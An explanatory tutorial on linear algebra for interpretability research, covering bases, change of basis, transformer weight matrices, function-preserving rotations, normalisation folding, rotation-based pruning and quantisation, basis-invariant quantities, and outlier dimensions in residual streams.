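# Linear algebra for reading neural network weights and activations

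## Vectors, bases and linear maps in a transformer

Linear algebra studies vectors, which can be added together and scaled, and linear maps, which are functions that preserve addition and scaling. Neural networks consist largely of these two things. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. It computes each list from the previous one mostly by multiplying by matrices of trained numbers, called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network has learned by studying its weights and activations, so they use linear algebra all the time.

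GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that people in the field often use for practice, keeps 768 numbers for each piece of its input text and updates them from layer to layer. These numbers describe an activation, and each one is a coordinate along an axis. A different choice of axes would give 768 other numbers for the same activation, just as rotating the grid on a map changes a hilltop's coordinates but not its location.

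In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith list four core things for beginners to understand about linear algebra: what a basis is, what a change of basis is, that a vector space is a geometric object that need not have a canonical basis, and that a matrix is a linear map between two vector spaces or from one space to itself. They list singular value decomposition, eigenvalues and orthogonal matrices as useful extras. For learning the basics, they recommend the 3Blue1Brown videos or Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*.

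### Vector spaces and bases

A vector space is a collection of objects that you can add together or multiply by numbers and always get another object in the collection. The usual example is Rⁿ, the set of all lists of n real numbers, so a GPT-2 Small activation of the kind just described is a point in R⁷⁶⁸. A subspace is a subset of a vector space that contains zero and all sums and multiples of its own elements. For example, the line x + y = 0 is a subspace of R², but the plane x + y + z = 1 is not a subspace of R³ because it doesn't contain zero.

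The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. The vectors are linearly independent if none of them lies in the span of the others. A basis of a space is a linearly independent set of vectors that spans it. Every basis of a given space has the same number of vectors, called the dimension of the space. A Harvard University handout gives the example of the basis (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) of three-dimensional space and the vector (4, 3, 5), which is the first basis vector plus two times the second plus three times the third. Its coordinates in that basis are therefore (1, 2, 3).

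Every vector can be written as a combination of the basis vectors because they span the space, and its coefficients are unique because the basis vectors are independent. TU Delft's *Change of basis* proves uniqueness by subtraction. Suppose a vector had two sets of coefficients, c₁, c₂, … and d₁, d₂, …. Subtracting one combination from the other gives zero, written as a combination of the basis vectors with coefficients c₁ − d₁, c₂ − d₂ and so on. A combination of independent vectors is zero only if all its coefficients are zero, so the two sets are the same. The order of the basis vectors also matters, since swapping two of them swaps the corresponding coordinates.

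In the standard basis, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, a vector's coordinates are its entries, so people easily confuse the vector with the list. This confusion is less likely outside computing, where someone who wants to describe a force or velocity with numbers must first pick axes. Very often, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why study finite-dimensional vector spaces in the abstract*, no choice is obviously best. A neural network always comes with axes already in place, but they come from the layout of an array in memory, and nobody assigned a meaning to axis 17. Some axes may still matter more than others because the architecture or the training treats them differently. Such axes form a privileged basis, but showing that a network has one requires a separate argument.

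### One vector and one map in two bases

Vectors here are columns, and (3, 1) is shorthand for the column with 3 above 1. The vector x = (3, 1) in the plane can be written in a new basis, b₁ = (1, 1) and b₂ = (1, −1). Since 2b₁ + b₂ = (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), x has coordinates (2, 1) in the new basis, though it is still the same arrow from the origin.

A rule for every vector follows from placing the basis vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix B. Multiplying B by a list of new coordinates x′ means taking the first coordinate's worth of b₁ and the second coordinate's worth of b₂ and adding them, which gives back the stored vector: x = Bx′. Because the columns of B are independent, B has an inverse, and

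x′ = B⁻¹x.

In this example B⁻¹ happens to be half of B, and multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (2, 1) as before.

A linear map is a function T from one vector space to another for which T(u + v) = T(u) + T(v) and T(cu) = cT(u), for all vectors u and v and every number c. Every vector is a weighted sum of basis vectors, so these conditions mean that the values of T on the basis vectors determine its value on every vector. The columns of a matrix are these values for the standard basis vectors.

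```
A = | 2   1 |        B = | 1   1 |
    | 1   2 |            | 1  -1 |
```

A sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 2), so it sends x = (3, 1) to (7, 5). In these coordinates, A appears to mix the two entries in a way that isn't very informative. But it sends the new basis vector b₁ to (3, 3), which is 3b₁, and it sends b₂ to (1, −1), which is b₂ itself. So A stretches the plane threefold along one diagonal and doesn't stretch it along the other. Its matrix in the new basis is diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two stretching factors are called the eigenvalues of A. As a check, diag(3, 1) takes x's new coordinates (2, 1) to (6, 1), and 6b₁ + b₂ is (7, 5).

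TU Delft derives the general formula in three steps. Start from new coordinates x′. Multiply by B to get the stored vector, Bx′. Apply the map to get ABx′. Then multiply by B⁻¹ to express the result in the new basis, B⁻¹ABx′. The matrix that does all three at once is

A′ = B⁻¹AB.

One cannot shuffle the factors to cancel B against B⁻¹, because matrix products depend on their order: B⁻¹BA would just be A.

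The new basis made A simpler because it was chosen with A in mind. TU Delft also works through an example in which a change of basis makes the matrix harder to read. In the basis (2, −1), (1, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1) becomes one third of the matrix with rows (−5, 2) and (4, 11). Both matrices describe the same map, since a change of basis neither adds nor removes information about it. Whether the change helps a reader depends on the basis chosen.

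If the map goes from one space to a different one, each space has its own basis. With the input basis in the columns of B and the output basis in the columns of C, the formula becomes A′ = C⁻¹AB. Most matrices in a transformer map between different spaces, so one can change the basis of either space without changing the basis of the other.

The entries of a matrix depend on the basis, but some properties, such as rank, do not. Appalachian State University's *Change of Basis and Similarity* treats these properties as intrinsic to the map. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs fill, or equivalently its number of independent columns. The matrix A above has rank two. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one because every output lies on the diagonal line through (1, 1). It sends every vector on the line x + y = 0 to zero, so later computation cannot recover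 from its output where on that line an input was.

A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors. This matters for transformers, which often map a large vector through a smaller space. A map from R⁷⁶⁸ to R⁷⁶⁸ that passes through a 64-dimensional space has 589,824 entries when written as a single matrix, but its rank is at most 64, so it sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero.

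### Lengths, angles and orthogonal matrices

Lengths and angles, which we have not needed so far, come from the dot product. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …. It equals the length of u times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. So it is zero when two nonzero vectors are perpendicular, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length.

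The vectors in an orthonormal basis have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if its columns form such a basis. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four equivalent conditions: Q preserves every dot product, Q preserves every length, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and the columns of Q are orthonormal. (Qᵀ, the transpose, is Q with rows and columns swapped, and the identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged.) The last two are equivalent because each entry of QᵀQ is the dot product of two columns of Q. They imply the first because (Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v. Geometrically, Q rotates or reflects the space.

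The basis vectors in the worked example are perpendicular, but they are not orthonormal because each has length √2. The squared length of x in stored coordinates is 3² + 1² = 10, but applying the same formula to the new coordinates (2, 1) gives 2² + 1² = 5. Dividing both basis vectors by √2 makes the basis orthonormal. The coordinates become (2√2, √2), whose squares add up to 8 + 2 = 10, and the matrix of the map is still diag(3, 1). Nanda and Smith ask newcomers to learn how changing to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis. The difference is that the familiar formulas for length and angle still hold in an orthonormal basis. Any other basis can represent the same vectors, but the formulas need a correction, and code that computes a similarity between two activations without that correction will return a different number.

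Orthogonal matrices are also convenient to work with because QᵀQ is the identity, so the inverse of Q is its transpose. Each new coordinate of x is therefore the dot product of x with the corresponding basis vector.

### Directions that a matrix writes and directions that it reads

Course slides from NYU's *Mathematical Tools for Neural and Cognitive Science* (2025) describe two ways to view the product of a matrix M and a vector x. Seen from the input side, the product is a weighted sum of the columns of M, with the entries of x as weights. Seen from the output side, it is a list of dot products of x with each row of M. Each column is a vector in the output space, which the matrix can add to an activation, while each row maps a vector in the input space to a single number.

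Interpretability researchers say that a component of a network reads a direction when it computes the dot product of the activation x with a row of weights, and writes a direction when it adds a multiple of a column of weights to x. The smallest component that does both has one row r and one column w. It computes the number rx and adds (rx)w to x.

In GPT-2 Small, r and w are both lists of 768 numbers, but they transform differently under a change of basis. A written column changes like any other vector, w′ = B⁻¹w. A row must give the same number in any coordinates. Since rx = rBB⁻¹x = (rB)x′, the new row is r′ = rB.

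The row (1, 0) returns the first stored coordinate, which is 3 for x = (3, 1). In the earlier basis, x has coordinates (2, 1) and the row becomes (1, 1), so their product is still 3. The column (1, 0) becomes (½, ½) in that basis, so a row and a column that store the same numbers can differ after a change of basis. Mathematicians say that rows belong to the dual space. Brown University's *Dual spaces and tensors* stresses that rows must transform this way if we want to keep multiplying them by columns as usual. For an orthogonal change of basis, rows and columns transform by the same rule because the inverse is the transpose, so papers that only rotate their activations don't need to be careful about the distinction.

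The distinction matters in practice even when nobody changes basis. Suppose one component of a network writes an amount a of the direction (1, 0), and another writes an amount b of (1, 1). The activation is then (a + b, b). Reading with the row (1, 0), which has the same entries as the first component's write direction, returns a + b, a mix of the two signals. The row (1, −1) returns a alone. The best row for detecting a signal therefore depends on the other signals in the activation as well as on the signal's own write direction. Reading along the write direction avoids mixing in the other signals only if the write directions are perpendicular.

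### The spaces and maps of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form meant for understanding a model rather than running it fast, and most later interpretability work uses the same description. The central object is the residual stream, one vector for each position in the text. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back through another, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

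The sizes below are for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). They come from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Shapes are rows by columns, so the second number is the size of the input. The glossary and Nanda's code library TransformerLens use row vectors and multiply from the right, so the two numbers are swapped there.

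| Step | From | To | Shape | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | vocabulary | residual stream | 768 × about 50,000 | yes |
| Layer norm (before each read) | residual stream | residual stream | – | no |
| Query, key and value maps W_Q, W_K, W_V (each) | residual stream | head space | 64 × 768 | yes |
| Softmax over attention scores | scores | attention weights | – | no |
| Head output W_O | head space | residual stream | 768 × 64 | yes |
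| MLP input W_in | residual stream | neurons | 3,072 × 768 | yes, apart from a bias |
| GELU | neurons | neurons | – | no |
| MLP output W_out | neurons | residual stream | 768 × 3,072 | yes, apart from a bias |
| Unembedding W_U | residual stream | vocabulary | about 50,000 × 768 | yes |

Larger models have the same structure but a wider residual stream. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while attention heads often stay at 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

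A model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding turns each token into a vector. In code this is a table lookup, but it is also a matrix product. If token number k is a list of zeros with a 1 in place k, multiplying W_E by that list picks out column k. Each column of W_E is therefore a write direction, the vector that one token places in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the text.

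An attention head moves information between positions. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, the head computes a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, each a vector of 64 numbers. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another scores how relevant the second position is to the first. In GPT-2, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For each position, the softmax function turns the permitted scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by W_O to return it to 768 dimensions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

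Many models built since GPT-2 handle position inside this step with rotary embedding, which uses orthogonal matrices. The model rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the score depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are rather than on their absolute positions. For vectors longer than two entries, the model pairs the entries and rotates each pair at its own rate.

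Most code concatenates the 12 averaged value vectors of a layer, one per head, and multiplies the result by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, multiplying each head's vector by its own block, and adding the 12 products. The heads' contributions to the residual stream are therefore additive and can be studied separately. Each head writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and two heads whose subspaces do not overlap need not interfere with each other. This separation is limited, because GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and 144 times 64 is 12 times the 768 dimensions available.

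The MLP acts on each position separately. W_in maps the residual stream to 3,072 numbers, GELU is applied to each number, and W_out maps the result back. A neuron is one of the 3,072 entries. In the column convention, its row of W_in is the direction it reads and its column of W_out is the direction it writes. The layer's output is the sum of what the neurons write, plus a bias. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, W_in and W_out contain about 4.7 million weights, about twice the 2.4 million in the four matrices of all 12 attention heads.

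Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U maps the residual stream to one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of the residual stream vector with that token's row of W_U, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 uses the transpose of W_E as its W_U, so it uses the same direction to embed a token and to compute that token's logit. Nanda dislikes this because it imposes a symmetry that language does not have. For example, "The" often follows a full stop but seldom precedes one.

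### Where the linearity stops

A quick test for linearity is to double the input and see whether the output doubles. The attention softmax fails this test. For two positions with scores of 1 and 0, it returns weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, but for scores of 2 and 0, it returns about 0.88 and 0.12. The scores themselves are not linear in the residual stream either, because each is the dot product of a query and a key that are both computed from it. Doubling every vector that enters the query and key maps quadruples the scores.

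GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. It maps 1 to about 0.84 and −1 to about −0.16, whereas a linear function that maps 1 to 0.84 must map −1 to −0.84. Without GELU, the MLP's two matrices could be replaced by their product W_out W_in, a single 768 × 768 matrix.

When a model adds a bias, a constant vector, after a matrix product, the resulting map is also not strictly linear, but this is harmless. Elhage and colleagues note that one can absorb biases into the weights by giving every activation an extra coordinate that always equals one.

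Layer norm is harder to handle because it includes a division that is not linear. Before each layer reads the residual stream, layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, since it removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), and so is multiplying the entries by fixed numbers. To see that the division is not linear, take the vector (3, 1), which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The first two steps turn it into (1, −1). They turn (6, 2) into the same vector, whereas a linear map would double the output. Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices and treat the division as a scale factor that varies with the input. Paths that pass through different layer norms carry different factors, so their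 sizes are not directly comparable from the weights alone.

Linear algebra is useful for analyzing attention largely because the non-linear parts can be held fixed. One runs the model on a text, records the attention weights and scale factors, and treats them as constants. In a transformer with no MLP layers, the map from tokens to logits is then linear up to biases, so its matrices can be multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on such models. They found no comparable way to handle the GELU in MLP layers and concluded that these layers would probably have to be understood neuron by neuron.

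## What a change of basis does and does not change in a network

So far, changing basis has meant describing the same network with different numbers. One can also edit the network itself, rotating its activations and adjusting the surrounding weights so that it still computes the same function. If a measurement gives different results on the original and edited networks, it can't be measuring a property of that function.

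### How the weights absorb a rotation

Suppose that one component writes the activation h = (3, 1) and a later component reads it with the row r = (1, 2). The reading is 3 + 2 = 5. The matrix R turns the plane anticlockwise by 90 degrees:

```
R = | 0  -1 |        R⁻¹ = |  0   1 |
    | 1   0 |              | -1   0 |
```

Multiplying the writing weights by R makes the first component write Rh = (−1, 3) instead of h. Multiplying the row by R⁻¹ from the right compensates for this and gives rR⁻¹ = (−2, 1). The new reading is 2 + 3 = 5, as before. The old row also gives 5 for this turned vector, but only by coincidence. For the activation (1, 0), which R turns into (0, 1), the old row gives 1 before the turn and 2 after it, while the new row gives the correct value, 1, after the turn.

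The same edit works for whole matrices. A writing matrix W becomes RW, a reading matrix V becomes VR⁻¹, and their product VR⁻¹RW is still VW. In a transformer, many components add to the same residual stream, so they must all use the same R. Then Rh + RWz = R(h + Wz), so the whole sum is multiplied by R. W_E, W_O and W_out are each multiplied by R on the left, as are position vectors and output biases. W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and W_U are each multiplied by R⁻¹ on the right. The logits don't change because the R⁻¹ in the unembedding cancels the R in the residual stream.

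### Privileged and non-privileged bases

R and R⁻¹ cancel in this way only if no operation between them acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, is such an operation: it replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. Turning (3, 1) gives (−1, 3), and applying ReLU then gives (0, 3). Applying ReLU first leaves (3, 1) unchanged, so turning it afterwards gives (−1, 3). No later matrix can repair the difference, because ReLU maps both (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) to (0, 3).

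ReLU and GELU privilege the standard basis of an MLP's hidden layer because they treat its directions differently from all others. If a basis isn't privileged, one can rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing any later step of the computation. Elhage and colleagues count tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis. On this view, it makes sense to ask what neuron 17 of an MLP responds to, but there is no similar reason to expect coordinate 17 of the residual stream, or of a query, key or value, to mean anything.

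A privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee it. Training, as well as the architecture, may privilege a basis. Trained residual streams have a few unusually large coordinates, and the main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer.

### The freedom inside MLPs and attention heads

How much one can change without affecting the output depends on the part of the model.

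| Part | Changes that keep the function |
|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | reordering, and scaling each by a positive number |
| GELU neurons | reordering |
| Heads within a layer | reordering |
| A head's values and output matrix | any invertible matrix |
| A head's queries and keys, without rotary encoding | any invertible matrix |
| A head's queries and keys, with rotary encoding | a rotation and a scaling of each rotary pair |
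| Residual stream with RMSNorm, after folding | any orthogonal matrix |

A ReLU neuron can be rescaled because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. If its reading row and bias double and its writing column halves, its contribution stays the same. GELU lacks this property. It maps 1 to about 0.84 and 2 to about 1.95, which is more than double. Many recent models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, in which each hidden entry is the product of a nonlinear gate and a second, linear reading. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the linear reading can be scaled up and the output column scaled down by the same factor without changing the output, provided the gate stays fixed.

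An attention head applies no nonlinearity between W_V and W_O. It only takes a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging commutes with any linear map. So for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. Queries and keys are combined by a dot product, so replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged. Each M has 4,096 entries, and each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads allows two such matrices, so about 1.2 million numbers can be chosen freely without changing the model's outputs.

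*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only weight changes that preserve the output of an attention layer considered on its own. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads share the same W_QᵀW_K, which holds for almost all weights. Sinusoidal position vectors don't affect this result, because the model adds them to the layer's input.

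With rotary encoding, a change of basis for the queries and keys can change their scores, because the encoding inserts a rotation between the query and the key that depends on the distance between the two tokens. For example, a query and a key that are both (1, 1) have a score of 2. If a change of basis doubles the query's first coordinate and halves the key's, the query becomes (2, 1), the key becomes (½, 1), and the score is still 2. But if the encoding then turns the key by 90 degrees, the original key becomes (−1, 1) and scores 0 with the original query, while the edited key becomes (−1, ½) and scores −1.5 with the edited query.

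A change of basis M leaves the network's output unchanged only if it commutes with the position encoding's rotations at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that, when each pair of coordinates turns at its own rate, M can only rotate and scale each pair. A 64-dimensional head has 32 pairs, so M has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. This restriction doesn't apply to the value and output matrices, because the encoding doesn't act on them. However, *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that when several query heads share one set of keys and values, they must also share the change of basis.

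### Normalisation and folding

Without normalisation, the residual stream would also allow a change of basis by any invertible matrix. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which an orthogonal matrix R preserves, so applying R before or after the division gives the same result.

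Stretching a coordinate doesn't commute with dividing by the root mean square. Doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 1) into (6, 1) and raises its root mean square from about 2.24 to 4.30, but leaves that of (0, 1) unchanged. The later weights would therefore have to apply a different correction to each activation, which a fixed matrix can't do.

The gains are also a problem, because they multiply each coordinate by its own number, but they can be folded into the weights. If n is the vector after division and g is the list of gains, a reading matrix W computes W diag(g) n, so one can store W diag(g) as the new reading matrix and set all the gains to one. With gains (2, 3), for example, the row (1, 2) becomes (2, 6). *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that, once the gains are folded in, a transformer with RMSNorm gives the same output after any orthogonal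 change of basis in the residual stream.

LayerNorm needs one more step because it also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this as a projection onto the subspace perpendicular to that direction, since the entries of the result add up to zero. Its matrix is P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the all-ones column and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, P has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and it sends (3, 1) to (1, −1). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the vector a length of √d.

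P removes the component along one direction, so it doesn't commute with most rotations. Projecting (3, 1) and then rotating it 90° counterclockwise gives (1, 1), but rotating first and then projecting gives (−2, 2). Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the projection into the components that write to the residual stream. They replace each writing matrix W with PW, which subtracts each column's mean from that column, and they treat the embedding the same way. The residual stream then always has zero mean, so the subtraction inside LayerNorm has no effect and the model becomes an RMSNorm model.

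*From Weights to Concepts*, a study of the image model CLIP, also subtracts the mean from each row of the reading matrices so that they ignore the all-ones direction. A learned LayerNorm bias β folds into the next layer's bias b, which becomes b + Wβ, where W is the original reading matrix. In GPT-2, folding subtracts each column's mean from W_E and multiplies the final LayerNorm gains into W_U, so the two matrices can no longer share weights.

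In practice the projection removes very little. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) measures the angle between hidden vectors and the all-ones vector and finds that the two are nearly perpendicular on average, even in Llama-3 8B, which was trained without mean subtraction.

### Rotating real models

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a rotation that is exact in theory might still damage a real model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports a test of this on a transformer with 200 million parameters. The model used a version of RMSNorm with a single learned scale, which needs no folding, and its matrices were multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix or that matrix's transpose. The test loss was about 3.02 nats before the change, and its average increase was much smaller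 than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

Engineers use this freedom to make models smaller. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions that account for most of the activations' squared length, then deletes the axes that account for the least. Each layer gets its own rotation, so the method inserts a matrix into the residual stream between layers to convert from one basis to the next. In 2024, Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

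Although the rotation preserves the model's output, deleting directions afterward can make its predictions much worse. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) reports that applying SliceGPT to Llama 3.2 3B at a pruning rate of 30% raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.76 to 57.17. A direction that contributes little to the activations' length can still matter to later layers, so the paper's own method also estimates how strongly the model's output depends on each direction before choosing what to delete. With that method, perplexity rose to 30.14.

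Rotation helps with quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and these must cover the whole range of a vector's entries. If one entry is huge, most of the others round to the same few levels. Rotation spreads the large entry across several coordinates. For example, rotating (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7). Rounding treats each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so the choice of basis affects a quantised network even where it made no difference to the original.

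*QuaRot* (2024) uses fixed random rotations for this purpose, and later methods learn them. In *ThinQuant* (2026), Makni, Lucas and Mazumder compared several of these methods on Llama-3 70B, which has a perplexity of 2.86 without quantisation. With 4-bit weights, activations, and stored keys and values, perplexity was 6.04 with QuaRot's rotations, 5.63 with their own method after 12 minutes of calibration, and 5.05 with SpinQuant, an older learned method, after 16.7 GPU-hours. Llama-3.1 405B has a perplexity of 1.44 without quantisation. With 4-bit weights and activations, its perplexity was 3.48 with QuaRot's rotations and 2.97 with their method.

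Perplexity may not be enough to test these methods. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that a learned rotation lowered the perplexity of a quantised Qwen3-1.7B from 10.86 to 10.62, but also lowered accuracy on a retrieval test by 3.6 percentage points. Some rotations also add computation. The earlier weights can't absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden layer, because it comes after the nonlinearity, so the model has to do at least part of the extra multiplication each time it runs.

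### Quantities that survive

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a rule for interpretability: if a quantity changes under a transformation that preserves the model's function, it is a property of the particular choice of weights and not of the function. The table applies the rule to some common quantities. Its last column would apply only to a residual stream without normalisation, but it shows which quantities depend on lengths and angles.

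| Quantity | Invertible change inside a head | Rotation of the residual stream | Any invertible change of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of W_V | changes | changes | changes |
| Rank of W_V | survives | survives | survives |
| Singular values of W_V | changes | survives | changes |
| Entries of W_O W_V | survives | changes | changes |
| Rank and eigenvalues of W_O W_V | survives | survives | survives |
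| Singular values of W_O W_V | survives | survives | changes |
| Eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K | survives | survives | changes |
| Angle between two residual stream vectors | survives | survives | changes |
| Angle between two keys | changes | survives | survives |
| Entries of W_U W_O W_V W_E | survives | survives | survives |

A change of basis preserves a matrix's eigenvalues but can change its singular values. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, while the definition of eigenvalues doesn't involve perpendicularity. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues 2 and −2 and singular values 4 and 1. Halving the first coordinate of the space turns it into the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), which has the same eigenvalues, but both singular values are now 2.

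A change of basis that replaces each residual stream vector x with Rx can change the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, because this matrix reads from the stream on both sides. It becomes (R⁻¹)ᵀW_QᵀW_K R⁻¹, which is guaranteed to equal R W_QᵀW_K R⁻¹, and so keep the same eigenvalues, only if R is orthogonal. With rotary encoding, W_QᵀW_K describes only the scores at distance zero. A full description needs a separate product for each distance, with the encoding's rotation for that distance between W_Qᵀ and W_K.

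These results assume folded weights. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column of W_V doesn't change the output, so the eigenvalues and singular values of an unfolded W_O W_V are partly arbitrary. Folding the gain into W_V removes this ambiguity.

Eigenvalues and singular values are easy to confuse. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues used this fact to speed up calculations with large matrices. Their code mistakenly treated the Frobenius norm the same way, but that norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, depends on the singular values. If A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and B has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then AB equals B, which has norm 1, but BA is zero. The error affected one diagram of how attention heads build on each other's output, and the corrected version showed more such connections.

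Some published methods also depend on angles between keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys that point in similar directions. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. KeyDiff may still work well, but the angles can't explain the model's attention. Yao and colleagues propose instead using the average squared change in score when one key replaces another, (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries. This value stays the same under any M because the change in Ω cancels the change in the keys.

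Gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes with each weight, can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the attention scores the same, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. This can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

Invariant quantities help trace where a model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) notes that someone can generally rotate a model's weights without detection because the outputs stay the same. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses spectral signatures that survive such changes to look for reused models. Another approach is to undo the changes before comparing models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) searches the allowed changes for the one that brings two models' weights closest together, and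 finds that even separately trained models differ largely by a rotation.

One objection to the rule is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles and lengths in those weights are facts about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that these facts are about the weights and the training procedure that produced them, so researchers who want to generalise from them must first show that they hold across random seeds and training runs.

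## Why trained residual streams still have special coordinates

The researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream, known as outlier dimensions, hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Their size is unexpected because the architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special role. A feature along a random direction in d dimensions adds only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, which is less than 3% in a stream 1,280 wide.

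Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause in their 2023 paper on privileged bases, using a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, and the number grew from earlier layers to later ones.

### The kurtosis test

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so the paper also uses kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from rare extreme values. If the numbers x have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their kurtosis is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution, and many papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. The test computes the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's activation, then averages over many tokens.

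A standard way to draw a random direction is to sample each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian, then rescale the vector to length one. Its coordinates therefore look Gaussian. If every feature lies along such a direction, an activation is a weighted sum of these vectors, and its coordinates look Gaussian too, because scaling and adding independent Gaussian variables gives another Gaussian. We therefore expect the coordinates to have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian.

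For example, 1,280 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation one have a kurtosis of about 3. Setting one coordinate to 20 raises it to about 74. A random rotation then spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, about 0.56 on each, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, where the kurtosis was far above 3 in the stored coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

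A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. If each coordinate held exactly one feature and the values of these features happened to be Gaussian, every axis would have its own meaning but the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues often expect features to be sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, and this exception doesn't apply to sparse features because they aren't Gaussian.

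### Normalisation and rounding

The outliers don't seem to come from LayerNorm, even though its mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm, which doesn't depend on the choice of orthonormal basis. This model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

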